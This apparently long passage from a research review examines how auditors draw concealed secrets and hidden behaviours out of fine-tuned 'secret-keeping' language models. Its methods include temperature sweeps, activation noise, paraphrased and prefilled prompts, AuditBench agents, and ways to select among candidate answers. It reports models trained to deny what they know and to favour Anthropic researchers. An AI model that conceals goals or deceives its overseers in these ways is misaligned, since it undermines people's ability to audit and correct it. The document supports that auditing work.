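In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how the success rate varies with temperature on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They used four models and typically drew 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. Nearly every question showed one of two patterns. When greedy decoding gave the right answer, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. When it gave a wrong answer, the success rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and fell again. A prompt that a secret-keeping model refuses under greedy decoding would presumably follow the second pattern, although its peak might be very low.

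They also looked at the range of temperatures over which a question keeps at least half of its best success probability. When success is rare, an auditor who stays within this range needs at most about twice as many responses as at the best temperature, so there is no need to find the peak exactly. In the worked example above, the range runs from about 1.2 to 3.8. In the measurements, the range narrowed as questions became harder, though only with the logarithm of difficulty. Longer answers may also narrow it, since every extra token is another chance to go wrong.

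An auditor could also divide the budget among several temperatures. Orly and colleagues calculated the best division from the measured success probabilities, and it beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some budgets. Most of that advantage disappeared when they let the single temperature change with the number of responses. Spreading the responses evenly over the temperature range did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature but never very badly, because some responses were always sampled at useful temperatures. An even spread looks like the sensible choice for an auditor who has no answer key to tune on.

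Majority voting, where the most frequent answer wins, provides more direct evidence that the best temperature can rise with the number of responses. Du and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems and found that lower temperatures tended to be better with few responses, while higher ones could be better with many. The best range changed little beyond 32 responses, so an auditor with 1,000 responses shouldn't expect to need a far higher temperature than one with 32.

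The best temperature also depended on the model's training. Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. It isn't clear which group a secret-keeping model belongs to, because its fine-tuning taught it both to use the secret and to deny it.

Their method for choosing a temperature, TURN, needs no correct answers. It raises the temperature in steps, plots the logarithm of the entropy, and picks the point where the curve starts to bend upwards, just before the responses collapse. For best-of-N sampling it adds 0.1, because only one response has to be good. An auditor could use TURN without knowing the secret if the model's operator reveals token probabilities. Neither Du's group nor Orly's group tested models trained to hide something, so the temperatures they recommend may not carry over to such models.

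### The temperature sweep on secret-keeping models

Cywiński and colleagues tried higher temperatures on secret-keeping models. They tested a range on a separate validation set, then used the best one for each family in the main evaluation on direct prompts. The table gives the auditor's scores out of 100, with the paper's reported margins. "Noise" means random noise added to the model's activations.

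| Family | Ordinary response | High temperature | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 1.6 ± 0.9 | 1.4 ± 0.6 |
| Secret Side Constraint | 13.4 ± 0.2 | 23.0 ± 0.6 | 16.8 ± 0.3 |
| User Gender | 50.5 ± 2.9 | 59.8 ± 3.2 | 57.1 ± 2.7 |

The gains on the last two families are real but small compared with those from prefilling, which scored above 95 on both. The researchers call high-temperature sampling largely ineffective, but it scored about as well as some white-box tools. On the Secret Side Constraint model, for example, the logit lens scored 21.4, slightly less than high-temperature sampling.

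The high-temperature scores come from reading a single high-temperature response, not a pool of them, alongside the original exchange. They aren't disclosure rates. No condition added a second response at temperature 1, so some of the gain may come from having another response to read rather than from the higher temperature.

The sweep also picked its temperatures by the auditor's success from single responses. In the two-prompt example above, that criterion would favor the lower temperature, even though the higher one does much better with 100 responses. It would also easily miss useful changes in rare disclosures. The increase from 0.09% to 0.41% in the worked example would add only a third of a point to a Taboo score, well within the margins in the table, but it would cut the required number of responses by almost 80%.

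Cywiński and colleagues attribute the gains to a loss of coherence. High-temperature responses from the User Gender models sometimes included gender-related tokens, such as gendered emojis, which gave the auditor a weak clue. The Secret Side Constraint model sometimes followed its hidden instruction instead of decoding it as asked. If the instruction was to use as few words as possible, for example, a very short reply would reveal it. In both cases the model's behaviour reveals the secret without the model stating it. An auditor who read many responses together could combine recurring clues.

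Raising the temperature barely changed the Taboo results, possibly because temperature preserves the ranking of tokens. When the researchers prefilled an opening that introduced the secret and drew 1,000 continuations at temperature 1, the model whose secret word was "gold" rarely refused but usually named a wrong word, often "secret". They suspect that training strongly suppressed the English token for the secret word. If other nouns now score higher than "gold" at that position, a higher temperature can narrow the gap but can't put "gold" ahead of them.

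### Adding noise to the activations

Fuzzing is a way of randomising the model's internal computation instead of the final draw. Cywiński and colleagues took the activation vector $h$ at one layer and replaced it with

$$h' = h + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, drawn independently for each component of the vector, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The hope is that the noise disrupts whatever the model learned for concealing the secret while leaving its knowledge of the secret intact. Earlier work, which they cite, had found that noise can make models reveal hidden information more often. The auditor only reads the resulting text, but somebody needs access to the activations to add the noise, so fuzzing is a white-box tool.

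They tried different layers and noise strengths for each family and used the best combination. Fuzzing scored below high-temperature sampling on all three families, although only the difference on the Secret Side Constraint model clearly exceeds the margins of error. An auditor who can already change the temperature would therefore have gained nothing from the extra access in this test. Adding noise to prefilling raised the Taboo score only from 4.3 to 4.7 and slightly lowered the other two, from 95.9 to 92.3 on the Secret Side Constraint model and from 95.5 to 95.1 on User Gender.

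The auditor again read only one fuzzed response, so the comparison doesn't show how fuzzing would do with a larger budget. In theory, noise in the activations has one advantage over temperature, because it can change the ranking of tokens. Across several responses with different random noise, a suppressed word might sometimes rank above its rivals and appear in the text, whereas it would rank below them at any temperature. Denials learned from hundreds of explicit examples may also withstand noise better than concealment that depends on reasoning through each reply, in which case these three families would be an unusually hard test.

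## Rewording the question instead of repeating it

Adding noise to a secret-keeping model's activations can change which token it ranks first, but this requires access to the model's internals. Rewording the question can have the same effect without that access. The model then has different text to continue, so every token score can change, and so can the probability that it reveals the secret.

Responses therefore vary for two reasons. Random sampling makes responses to the same prompt differ (within-prompt variation), and some prompts are more likely than others to draw out the secret (between-prompt variation). *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) calls these randomness inconsistency and paraphrase inconsistency.

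Suppose one phrasing in ten gets the model to disclose the secret half the time and the other nine never do. An auditor who picks one phrasing at random and draws 20 responses to it succeeds about 10% of the time, because the extra responses help only if that phrasing works. An auditor who draws one response to each of 20 randomly chosen phrasings has a 5% chance of disclosure with each response, and a chance of $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of at least one disclosure. The table shows the cases between these two, all with 20 responses in total.

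| Phrasings | Responses to each | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 19% |
| 5 | 4 | 39% |
| 10 | 2 | 54% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |

In every row, the expected number of disclosures is one. With a single phrasing, the auditor gets about ten disclosures one time in ten and none otherwise, so most disclosures only repeat a secret the auditor has already seen.

Spreading the responses never lowers the chance of a disclosure if the auditor draws all the phrasings from the same pool. Let $p$ be the disclosure probability of a random phrasing and $\bar p$ its average over the pool. Then

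$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^m\right] \ge (1-\bar p)^m$$

The left side is the chance that $m$ responses to one random phrasing all fail, and the right side is the same chance for one response to each of $m$ random phrasings. For $m$ above 1, the two are equal only if every phrasing has the same disclosure probability. The inequality assumes that the auditor can't tell good phrasings from bad ones. Someone who already knows the phrasing that works half the time would do better to repeat it, since five responses give a 97% chance of disclosure.

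A few prompts may account for most of the disclosures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measured the probability that a response to a given query shows some unwanted behaviour. Many queries had small but nonzero probabilities, often below 1%, and much of the risk came from the queries with the highest probabilities in the sample. The 99th percentile of these probabilities roughly estimates the highest among 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile the highest among 10,000. An auditor wants the query most likely to produce a disclosure, and only new prompts can raise that maximum probability.

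### How many independent responses a batch is worth

Between-prompt variation also affects researchers who want to estimate an average disclosure rate, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two responses to the same prompt. For yes-or-no outcomes,

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

It is 0 if all prompts have the same disclosure probability, and 1 if each prompt leads to disclosure either always or never. For the ten phrasings in the example, it is 0.47.

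If researchers draw $n$ responses in total, with $m$ to each prompt, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

This is the number of independent responses that would estimate the average equally well. The denominator accounts for the fraction $\rho$ of its variance that each response shares with each of the $m-1$ other responses to its prompt. With 10 prompts, 10 responses to each and $\rho$ = 0.5, the 100 responses are equivalent to $100/5.5$, or about 18, independent ones. One response to each of 100 prompts would give an effective size of 100. Drawing more responses to the same 10 prompts hardly helps, because the effective size can't exceed $10/\rho$, which is 20.

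At the same correlation, the 1,000 responses in the Taboo evaluation set (100 prompts with 10 responses each) would be equivalent to about 182 independent responses. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it gives only a rough estimate of the chance of a disclosure. In the table row with ten phrasings, the 20 responses are equivalent to 13.6 independent ones, for which the at-least-one formula predicts a 50% chance, while the true chance is 54%.

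In practice, the correlation between responses to the same prompt depends heavily on what researchers measure. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They used 10 prompts and drew 100 responses for each pair of model and prompt. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the choice of prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. The rest came from differences between models and from prompts that suited some models better than others. For a single model, these shares imply correlations of about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. Ten responses to each of ten prompts would therefore give as much information as about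 12 independent responses for originality and 26 for the number of ideas. These results show how widely the correlation can vary, but brainstorming is very different from keeping a secret, so neither value should be used to plan an audit.

Estimating $\rho$ requires at least two responses to some of the prompts. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the wording of standard test questions and ran each version once. They attributed up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly to the altered wording, but they treat this as an upper bound because some of it may be sampling noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured variation from sampling and from wording separately, with 10 random seeds for one wording and then 30 wordings at temperature zero. When a model returned fewer than two valid answers, for example because it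 refused, the researchers recorded the sampling variation as undefined instead of zero. Audits of secret-keeping models need the same caution, because even a hundred consistent refusals to one prompt aren't evidence about how the model would respond to a different prompt.

### Ten nearly identical prefixes

Cywiński and Ryd's group found that wording can matter enormously or not at all, depending on the model. Before their main evaluation of prefilling, they tried ten prefixes for each model family on a validation set and kept the best one. The ten prefixes for each family had nearly the same meaning. Each introduced the assistant's answer and stopped just before giving it.

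| Family | Worst prefix | Best prefix | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Gender | 44.6% | 88.0% | how often the auditor names the right gender |
| Secret Side Constraint | 98% | 100% | GPT-4's rating of how close the guess is |
| Taboo | 0% | 0% | how often the auditor names the right word |

Random guessing would score 50% on User Gender, and six of the ten prefixes scored within 10 points of that. The average was 59%. All ten percentages are consistent with 92 trials per prefix, which would mean a standard error of about 5 points. Many of the differences between the weaker prefixes could therefore be chance, but the best prefix clearly stands out, and it also scored 95.5 in the main evaluation.

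That 95.5 is the result for the best of ten prefixes, which the researchers could pick only because they knew the answer. An auditor who had written a single prefix might easily have concluded that prefilling doesn't work on this model. Repetition wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because the researchers generated the prefilled responses at temperature zero. An auditor who doesn't know the secret would have to practise first on models with known secrets, or try several prefixes and combine the results.

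Rewording didn't help with the Secret Side Constraint model, because every prefix worked, or with Taboo on the validation set, because no prefix worked without added noise. With noise in the activations, two of the ten prefixes produced correct guesses, one in 1% of trials and the other in 2%. In the main evaluation, the chosen Taboo prefix succeeded without noise, but only 4.3% of the time. Trying different wordings helps when some work and others don't, which an auditor can only find out by trying a few.

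The variant in which the model continues the user's side of the conversation was just as sensitive. For Taboo and User Gender, the researchers tested all 100 pairings of ten assistant messages with ten openings for the user's turn and used the best pair in the main evaluation.

An average over prompts can hide how much the wording matters. On the direct Taboo prompts, the auditor who read an ordinary response named the secret word 1.1% of the time. Leaving lucky guesses aside, this could mean that about one prompt in 100 always works, or that every prompt works about 1% of the time. In the first case, sampling one response to each of the 100 prompts would almost certainly reveal the secret, while sampling 100 responses to one random prompt would reveal it about 1% of the time. In the second case, both plans would succeed about 63% of the time.

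### Varied prompts from an auxiliary model

*AuditBench* is the largest test of varied prompts against hidden behaviours. It has 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, because the researchers combined two ways of teaching a behaviour with two ways of discouraging confession. They taught each behaviour through either 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows it or 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. To discourage confession, they either trained the model to imitate responses from which they had removed any admission, or used a stronger method, KTO, which also penalised the original confessions.

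The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write system prompts, send messages and hold conversations with the target model. After using up a fixed token allowance, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

Three of the extra tools changed how the agent could sample from the target. The first was prefilling, the second (user persona sampling) had the target write the user's next message, and the third (text completion) had it continue plain text with no chat format. The researchers then built a second version of each tool, in which an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 different prompts, optionally guided by a hint from the agent. The tool returned all the prompts with the target's responses.

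| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus one of the three plain sampling tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat plus prefilling with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat plus user persona sampling with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat plus text completion with many varied prompts | 58.0% |

These gains came mostly from the models trained on documents, where text completion with varied prompts reached 86.6% after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after KTO. Text completion probably benefited from matching the form in which these models had learned about their behaviour. On models trained on demonstrations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after KTO, when no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points and nine of the twelve did worse.

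White-box tools helped less. On document-trained models with the milder training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After KTO, the tools averaged 3 to 4 points below ordinary chat, however the models had learned their behaviour.

The comparison doesn't show that variety produced the gains, because volume rose with it. A plain tool returns one response per call, while the assisted version returns up to 100 responses to up to 100 different prompts. How often agents used the tools also changed, and they never called the plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Separating these effects would take a third version of each tool that draws 100 responses to a single prompt.

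Varying the prompts must have mattered for some behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, so a prompt that doesn't involve such a person has almost no chance of revealing this, however often the agent repeats it. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this behaviour. User persona sampling with varied prompts found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, both with the milder training. The target kept writing messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. Flattery, by contrast, shows up in ordinary responses, and the agent reliably found it through chat alone.

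A large set of varied prompts can be wasted if most of them test for the wrong behaviours. The researchers also tried Petri, an open-source tool that expands short instructions into test conversations. They ran 106 of its default instructions three times on each model and gave the agent the 50 highest-scoring conversations. The agent's success rate fell to 30.9%. Most of the instructions concerned high-stakes sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviours involve. The results helped with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone) but hurt with one that cares strongly about animal welfare (37 of 64, against 60). Part of the loss came from the agent questioning the target only about a third as often once it had read the summaries.

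Programming problems offer a cleaner test because the number of attempts can be held fixed. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) used the 164 problems that OpenAI had written for Codex and allowed ten solutions to each. The model was given either the same question ten times or versions rephrased by another model. Compared with repetition, the best rephrasing method raised pass@10 by 6.5% to 13.7% in relative terms, depending on the model. Translating the question into Chinese and back raised it by 5.7%. These gains are much smaller than those in *AuditBench*. Solving a programming problem doesn't involve withholding information, so there may be less for a new wording to get around.

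### Paraphrased questions about stored facts

Researchers first used paraphrases this way to find out which facts a model had learned. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns facts into sentences with a missing word, using one handwritten template for each kind of fact. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model might know a fact but fail on a particular template. A score from one template is therefore only a lower bound on what the model knows.

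Researchers collected other phrasings of the prompts from Wikipedia and made paraphrases by translating templates into German and back. With the handwritten templates, the smaller version of BERT got 31.1% of the facts right. Using the best single prompt for each kind of fact raised this to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6%. When a fact counted as known if any prompt retrieved it, the figure was 52.6%. This last measure is pass@k with different wordings in place of random draws, and it also requires an answer key.

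Small changes in wording could have large effects. When Jiang and colleagues changed "plays in" to "plays at" in a template about athletes' positions, accuracy rose by 23.2 points. A simple average across prompts worked best with two or three of the phrasings from Wikipedia, or with five paraphrases. Adding more prompts after that diluted the better ones with weaker ones.

Later work kept the idea of a lower bound. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) placed completed examples of the same kind of fact before the blank. More recent models are still sensitive to small changes in the prompt. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) tested methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a question. An extra space, a typo or a new order of the answer options changed many of the verdicts. Agreement between the verdicts before and after such a change ranged from 0.27 to 0.86, where 1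 means complete agreement.

### When a paraphrase becomes a new strategy

Linguists can classify a paraphrase by what it changes. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) distinguishes 26 types of change, including changes in vocabulary, grammar and the order of ideas, and applies them to prompts for 120 tasks. Romanou and colleagues instead consider the meaning preserved if the correct answer stays the same and the reworded question keeps all the information needed to find it.

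The second test works well for exam questions, but it is too broad for secrets. A polite question, a fake debugging command and a request to spell the word letter by letter all have "gold" as the correct answer, so the test would count all the direct Taboo prompts as paraphrases of one another, even though they are different strategies in the everyday sense. The direct prompts for the Secret Side Constraint model are much closer to real paraphrases, since most of them just ask what the encoded string says. A more useful test for an auditor is whether the new prompt changes something the denial training may have relied on, such as who is asking, the pretext, whose turn the model is writing or the form of the answer.

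By this test, some apparent rewordings are new questions. The largest gain Jiang and colleagues report for a single template, 60 points, came from replacing "is affiliated with the … religion" with "who converted to …". Those are different facts about a person, although the answer is usually the same.

Translation is harder to classify. In *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025) treat phrasing and language as separate dimensions, and they improved accuracy on mathematics problems by combining answers across both. For Taboo, rewording the English prefix had not helped, but Cywiński and colleagues report that prefilling worked notably better when they also asked for the word in another language. This fits their suspicion that training had suppressed the English token, since a translated answer doesn't need that token. Translation keeps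 the meaning of the request but works here by avoiding the obstacle, so it makes more sense to count it as a new strategy than as rewording.

The distinction affects how an auditor should use a limited number of attempts, because paraphrases of one strategy tend to fail together. The effective-sample-size formula also applies to strategies in place of prompts. If ten paraphrases of one strategy have outcomes with a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to only 2.7 independent attempts. Paraphrases written by a language model may be especially alike. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, these lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by at most 0.4 points on average, while typos and similar changes to words lowered it by up to 6.5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing model may have standardised the language. An auditor who asks for 20 rewordings of a failed question may therefore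 get 20 prompts with almost the same disclosure probability.

When no strategy looks more promising than another, the auditor should spread responses across strategies first, then across phrasings, and repeat a prompt only when there are no new ones left to try. But once a response gives something away, the auditor will want to write the next prompts around that clue, as the *AuditBench* agent could by passing a hint to the auxiliary model.

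## Best-of-N sampling and the problem of picking the right answer

After asking in many different ways, an auditor may have the secret somewhere in the responses without knowing it. Suppose a Taboo model gives 100 responses to prompts that push it to name a word. Sixty are refusals, 25 name the word "secret", 14 name other nouns and one names "gold". Someone who knows that the secret word is "gold" would count this as a success, but the auditor has up to 16 candidate words and must choose one.

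Researchers use the name best-of-N for both of these situations. It can mean that a scorer who knows the secret looks through N attempts and counts a success if any of them is right, which is pass@k under another name. It can also mean that a selector, a rule that doesn't know the secret, picks one attempt out of N, and only that attempt counts. Nobody in a real audit knows the secret, so the auditor needs a selector to arrive at a guess. The chance that the guess is right is a product:

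$$P(\text{right guess}) = P(\text{secret among candidates}) \times P(\text{selector picks it} \mid \text{secret among candidates})$$

More responses raise the first factor, but they also bring in more wrong candidates, which can lower the second.

### Ten thousand attempts at mathematics problems

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how large the gap between the two kinds of success can be. They drew 10,000 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. At least one solution was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 solutions per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000.

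They also tried three selectors. One chose the most common answer, one chose the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score responses), and one took a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same range, the selector that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The most common answer stops improving with more samples because, on many of the hard problems, 1% or fewer of the solutions were right, and drawing more doesn't change which answer comes up most. The reward model's failure is more surprising, because it could in principle have identified a rare correct solution by its reasoning. The researchers read 105 correct solutions to a set of easier problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, so a selector could have used the reasoning as evidence.

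Results look very different when software can check each attempt. On a set of real bug reports, a DeepSeek coding model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, because the tests that came with the code could accept or reject each fix. (Even these checks were imperfect. For 11.3% of the bugs, the tests gave inconsistent verdicts on the same fix.)

These are old models, and a current model would probably judge mathematics much better. But secrets pose a further difficulty, because a response that just names "gold" has no reasoning to check, unlike a mathematical solution, which a judge can check against the problem.

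### Hits and guesses in the Taboo study of May 2025

The first Taboo study by Cywiński and colleagues is the clearest evidence on how the two kinds of success differ for planted secrets, because it reports both for each method. The researchers made ten attempts on each of 20 models. The columns show how often at least one attempt was right (pass@10), how often the most frequent guess was right, and the share of all attempts that were right.

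| Method | Pass@10 | Most frequent guess | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prefilling, no game first | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| Prefilling after three hints | 70% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Second model guessing from hints | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
| SAE, top feature | 35% | 10% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 20% | 35% |
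| SAE, top five features | 55% | 10% | 35% |

Each model accounts for 5 percentage points in the first two columns. The 17.5% for adversarial prompts is an average over four sets of ten prompts, each set using a different kind of trick. Prompts in the best set requested the word as if for a dictionary or catalogue, and at least one of them succeeded on 30% of the models. The worst set, which requested the contents of program variables, succeeded on 5%. An auditor who used all 40 prompts would therefore have drawn the word from between six and 14 models, but only 19 of the 800 responses contained it.

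The most frequent guess was never right for these prompts, but this result may slightly understate what an auditor could find. The researchers checked whether each response contained the secret word, and most responses without it were presumably refusals or hints rather than competing guesses. An auditor who set the refusals aside might sometimes notice a single response that revealed the word.

Prefilling after three hints and guessing from hints did about equally well on average, at 57.5% and 54.5%. But prefilling succeeded on only 14 of the 20 models, in about eight out of ten attempts on each, while the second model guessed correctly for 19 models, in fewer than six out of ten attempts on each. If prefilling fails on a model, another prefix of the same kind will probably fail too, while another hint has a fair chance of leading to the right guess. The vote also worked well on hints, picking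 the right word for 16 of the 19 models on which the word came up at all.

With five tokens per prompt, the logit lens did much worse at this second step. The secret word appeared in at least one of its ten lists for 15 models but was the most frequent candidate for only four, one fewer than when the researchers took only the top token. The longer lists added the right word but also other words that recurred for different reasons.

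Ten lists of five allow up to 50 guesses, so the 75% shouldn't be compared with the second model's 95%, which comes from ten. The single-token row allows the same number of guesses and gives 35%. The SAE rows depend on even more help. The researchers, who knew the 20 words, first worked out by hand which feature matched each one, then counted a hit when that feature ranked high enough. An auditor would have to interpret the features without those matches.

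The study used greedy decoding, so none of the ten attempts was a repeated sample, and the hint prompts were worded almost identically ("Give me a hint!", "Give me a clue!"). The table therefore shows the results of trying ten wordings, and we can't tell from it what ten or a thousand random draws would have added.

The second model's result is also uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about which model made the guesses. It was Gemma 3 12B according to the main text, but Gemini 2.5 Flash according to an appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the conversations from which the Taboo models learned to give hints, so if it was the guesser, the hints may have been unusually easy for it to interpret. The researchers put little weight on the method because they doubt it would work on a model that was hiding an objective rather than playing a guessing game.

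### Guess allowances and what chance alone would score

An auditor's score depends as much on the number of guesses allowed as on the method. If $M$ candidates are equally likely and the auditor makes $g$ different guesses, the chance of being right by luck is $g/M$.

| Equally likely candidates | 1 guess | 5 guesses | 10 guesses | 50 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | certain | certain | certain |
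| 14 | 7% | 36% | 71% | certain |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

When some candidates are more likely than others, a sensible auditor guesses those first, and the chance that one of the guesses is right is the sum of their probabilities. The 20 Taboo words came from a list of 1,000 common nouns. Someone with only the list would succeed about 1% of the time with ten guesses and 5% with 50, so luck explains very little of the logit lens's 75% success rate. Allowing more guesses still matters, because a method that ranks the right word fourth gets full credit.

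For the Secret Side Constraint model in October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues scored the best of the auditor's five guesses, which raises the score even when the guesses are poor. Suppose each guess has a 10% chance of being half right, worth 50 points out of 100, and is otherwise worth nothing. One guess scores 5 on average. The best of five independent guesses scores

$$50 \times (1-0.9^5) \approx 20$$

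A hidden instruction can also be fairly easy to guess by luck. When the researchers checked that the model had learned to follow new instructions, their 20 test cases included "show maximum excitement", "demonstrate wild enthusiasm" and "express boundless energy". A vague guess about enthusiasm would come fairly close to all three. The auditor's score of 13.4 from an ordinary response to a direct prompt may therefore reflect very little knowledge of the instruction.

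With ordinary chat, the agent in *AuditBench* had the right answer among its ten guesses 35.5% of the time. Its first choice was probably right less often. Its instructions urged it to keep candidates it was unsure about, which is good advice when only the best guess counts. Ten different behaviours picked at random from the list of 14 would include the right one 71% of the time, but the agent's chance of a lucky match was much lower, because it didn't have the list and its instructions warned that vague descriptions wouldn't count.

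Scoring against an answer key can also be too strict. The underlying Llama model had quirks before the researchers added any, so the agent could describe something true about a model and still be marked wrong.

### When a short list is enough

Cywiński and colleagues use pass@10 as their main measure, even though it relies on a scorer who knows the word. They argue that a short list of possible secrets is a reasonable practical goal, since a person can often check a few candidates by hand and only one has to be right.

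This is convincing when candidates are easy to check against something outside the model. If the secret is a password, the auditor can try ten passwords. If it is the name of a company whose products the model favours, the auditor can look for payments from that company. But nothing outside a Taboo model records that its word is "gold". The auditor can only check a candidate against the model's own behaviour, and having a short list doesn't provide a way to do that. Wrong guesses can also cause problems if the system locks after three attempts or if each candidate is an accusation against somebody.

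Longer lists make the argument weaker still. Suppose the secret is on the list, and a check accepts the right candidate 90% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time. With ten candidates, the check accepts an average of 0.9 right ones and 0.45 wrong ones, so about two thirds of those it accepts are right. With 500 candidates, which a thousand responses at a high temperature can easily produce, it accepts about 25 wrong ones, and fewer than 4% of those it accepts are right.

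### Asking the model to confirm

The simplest way to select an answer is to ask the model whether each candidate is right. A "yes" helps only if the model says it more often for the right candidate than for wrong ones, and the first Taboo models had only denials in their training data. If a model says "no" to every word, its answers don't help identify the right candidate.

The text after the "no" may still be useful. In one of the Cywiński group's sample conversations, a user asks a model whose secret word is "song" whether the word is "voice". The model replies that the word isn't "voice" but something a voice produces. An auditor could ask the model about every candidate and look for a denial that differs from the rest, though the right word might equally get an ordinary denial.

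Confessions can mislead too. One tool in *AuditBench* was meant to make the target more honest by adding a direction to its activations. The altered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour. The agent followed these leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

### Letting another model judge the candidates

A judge model can rate how well each candidate fits what the secret-keeping model has written. In the October 2025 study, Cywiński and colleagues used ratings of this kind to check that a Taboo model had learned its word. They gave GPT-4 a hint and the true word and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the hint was to point to that word. An auditor could ask the same question with each candidate in place of the true word and keep the candidate with the highest average rating.

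Such a judge needs text that narrows down the word, which refusals don't provide. A hint that the word is a precious metal fits "silver" and "platinum" as well as "gold", while a hint about alchemists and lead fits only "gold".

A judge can also settle on the wrong description even when the evidence is plain. One *AuditBench* model becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's conversation summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

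### Ranking candidates by the model's own probabilities

An auditor with access to token probabilities can skip sampling. They prefill an opening such as "My secret word is" and read off the probability of each candidate as the next word. This gives a score even to words that would never turn up in a thousand responses. But common words get high probabilities whatever the secret is, so it makes sense to compare the model with the one it was trained from:

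$$s(c) = \log p_{\text{secret}}(c \mid x) - \log p_{\text{original}}(c \mid x)$$

Here $c$ is the candidate and $x$ is the prompt with its opening. A score above zero means the additional training made the candidate more likely. If the original and trained models both give "secret" a probability of 30% after this opening, the word scores zero and drops out, however often it appears in the responses.

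This selector may work poorly on Taboo. If training pushed down the English token for the secret word, as Cywiński and colleagues suspect, the secret could score unusually low instead of high, so the auditor should look at both ends of the ranking. Scoring each candidate in translation might also help. Neither Taboo study tried this ranking on the model's final output. The logit lens does something similar with the scores at a middle layer, and its top token was right in 16.5% of attempts. The ranking also requires the original model, which an auditor of a commercial system may not have.

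### Testing what each candidate predicts

The most promising way to pick the right candidate seems to be for the auditor to work out how the model would behave if each one were true, then ask a question whose answer would differ depending on which is true. This doesn't require the model to confirm any of them.

In User Gender, an auditor's success depends heavily on the question. On everyday questions whose best answer rarely depends on gender, the Cywiński group's auditor named the right gender from a response 51.8% of the time, barely better than chance. But the models did well on the two-option questions that the researchers used to check the models' training, such as whether the user's recommended iron intake was above 15 mg a day or around 8 mg. An auditor with two candidates could therefore probably identify the right one by asking a few such questions, even though the model denies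 knowing the answer.

For the Secret Side Constraint model, the auditor could give each candidate instruction to the original model in plain English, ask it the same question, and see which reply is most like the secret-keeping model's. Taboo candidates are harder to separate this way, because the Taboo model does little with its word besides give hints about it.

The agent in *AuditBench* had instructions to run four versions of a test for each suspected trigger: the trigger itself, a close neighbour that differed in one respect, an unrelated value of the same kind, and a neutral baseline. It was then to report the narrowest trigger that the results supported. The agent used this method to expose the model that favours Anthropic researchers, comparing that model's treatment of people from different AI companies.

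A single lead was often enough to start such testing. One model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, in 8 when it had SAE features about governance and regulation to follow up, and in 15 with black-box prefilling using many varied prompts.

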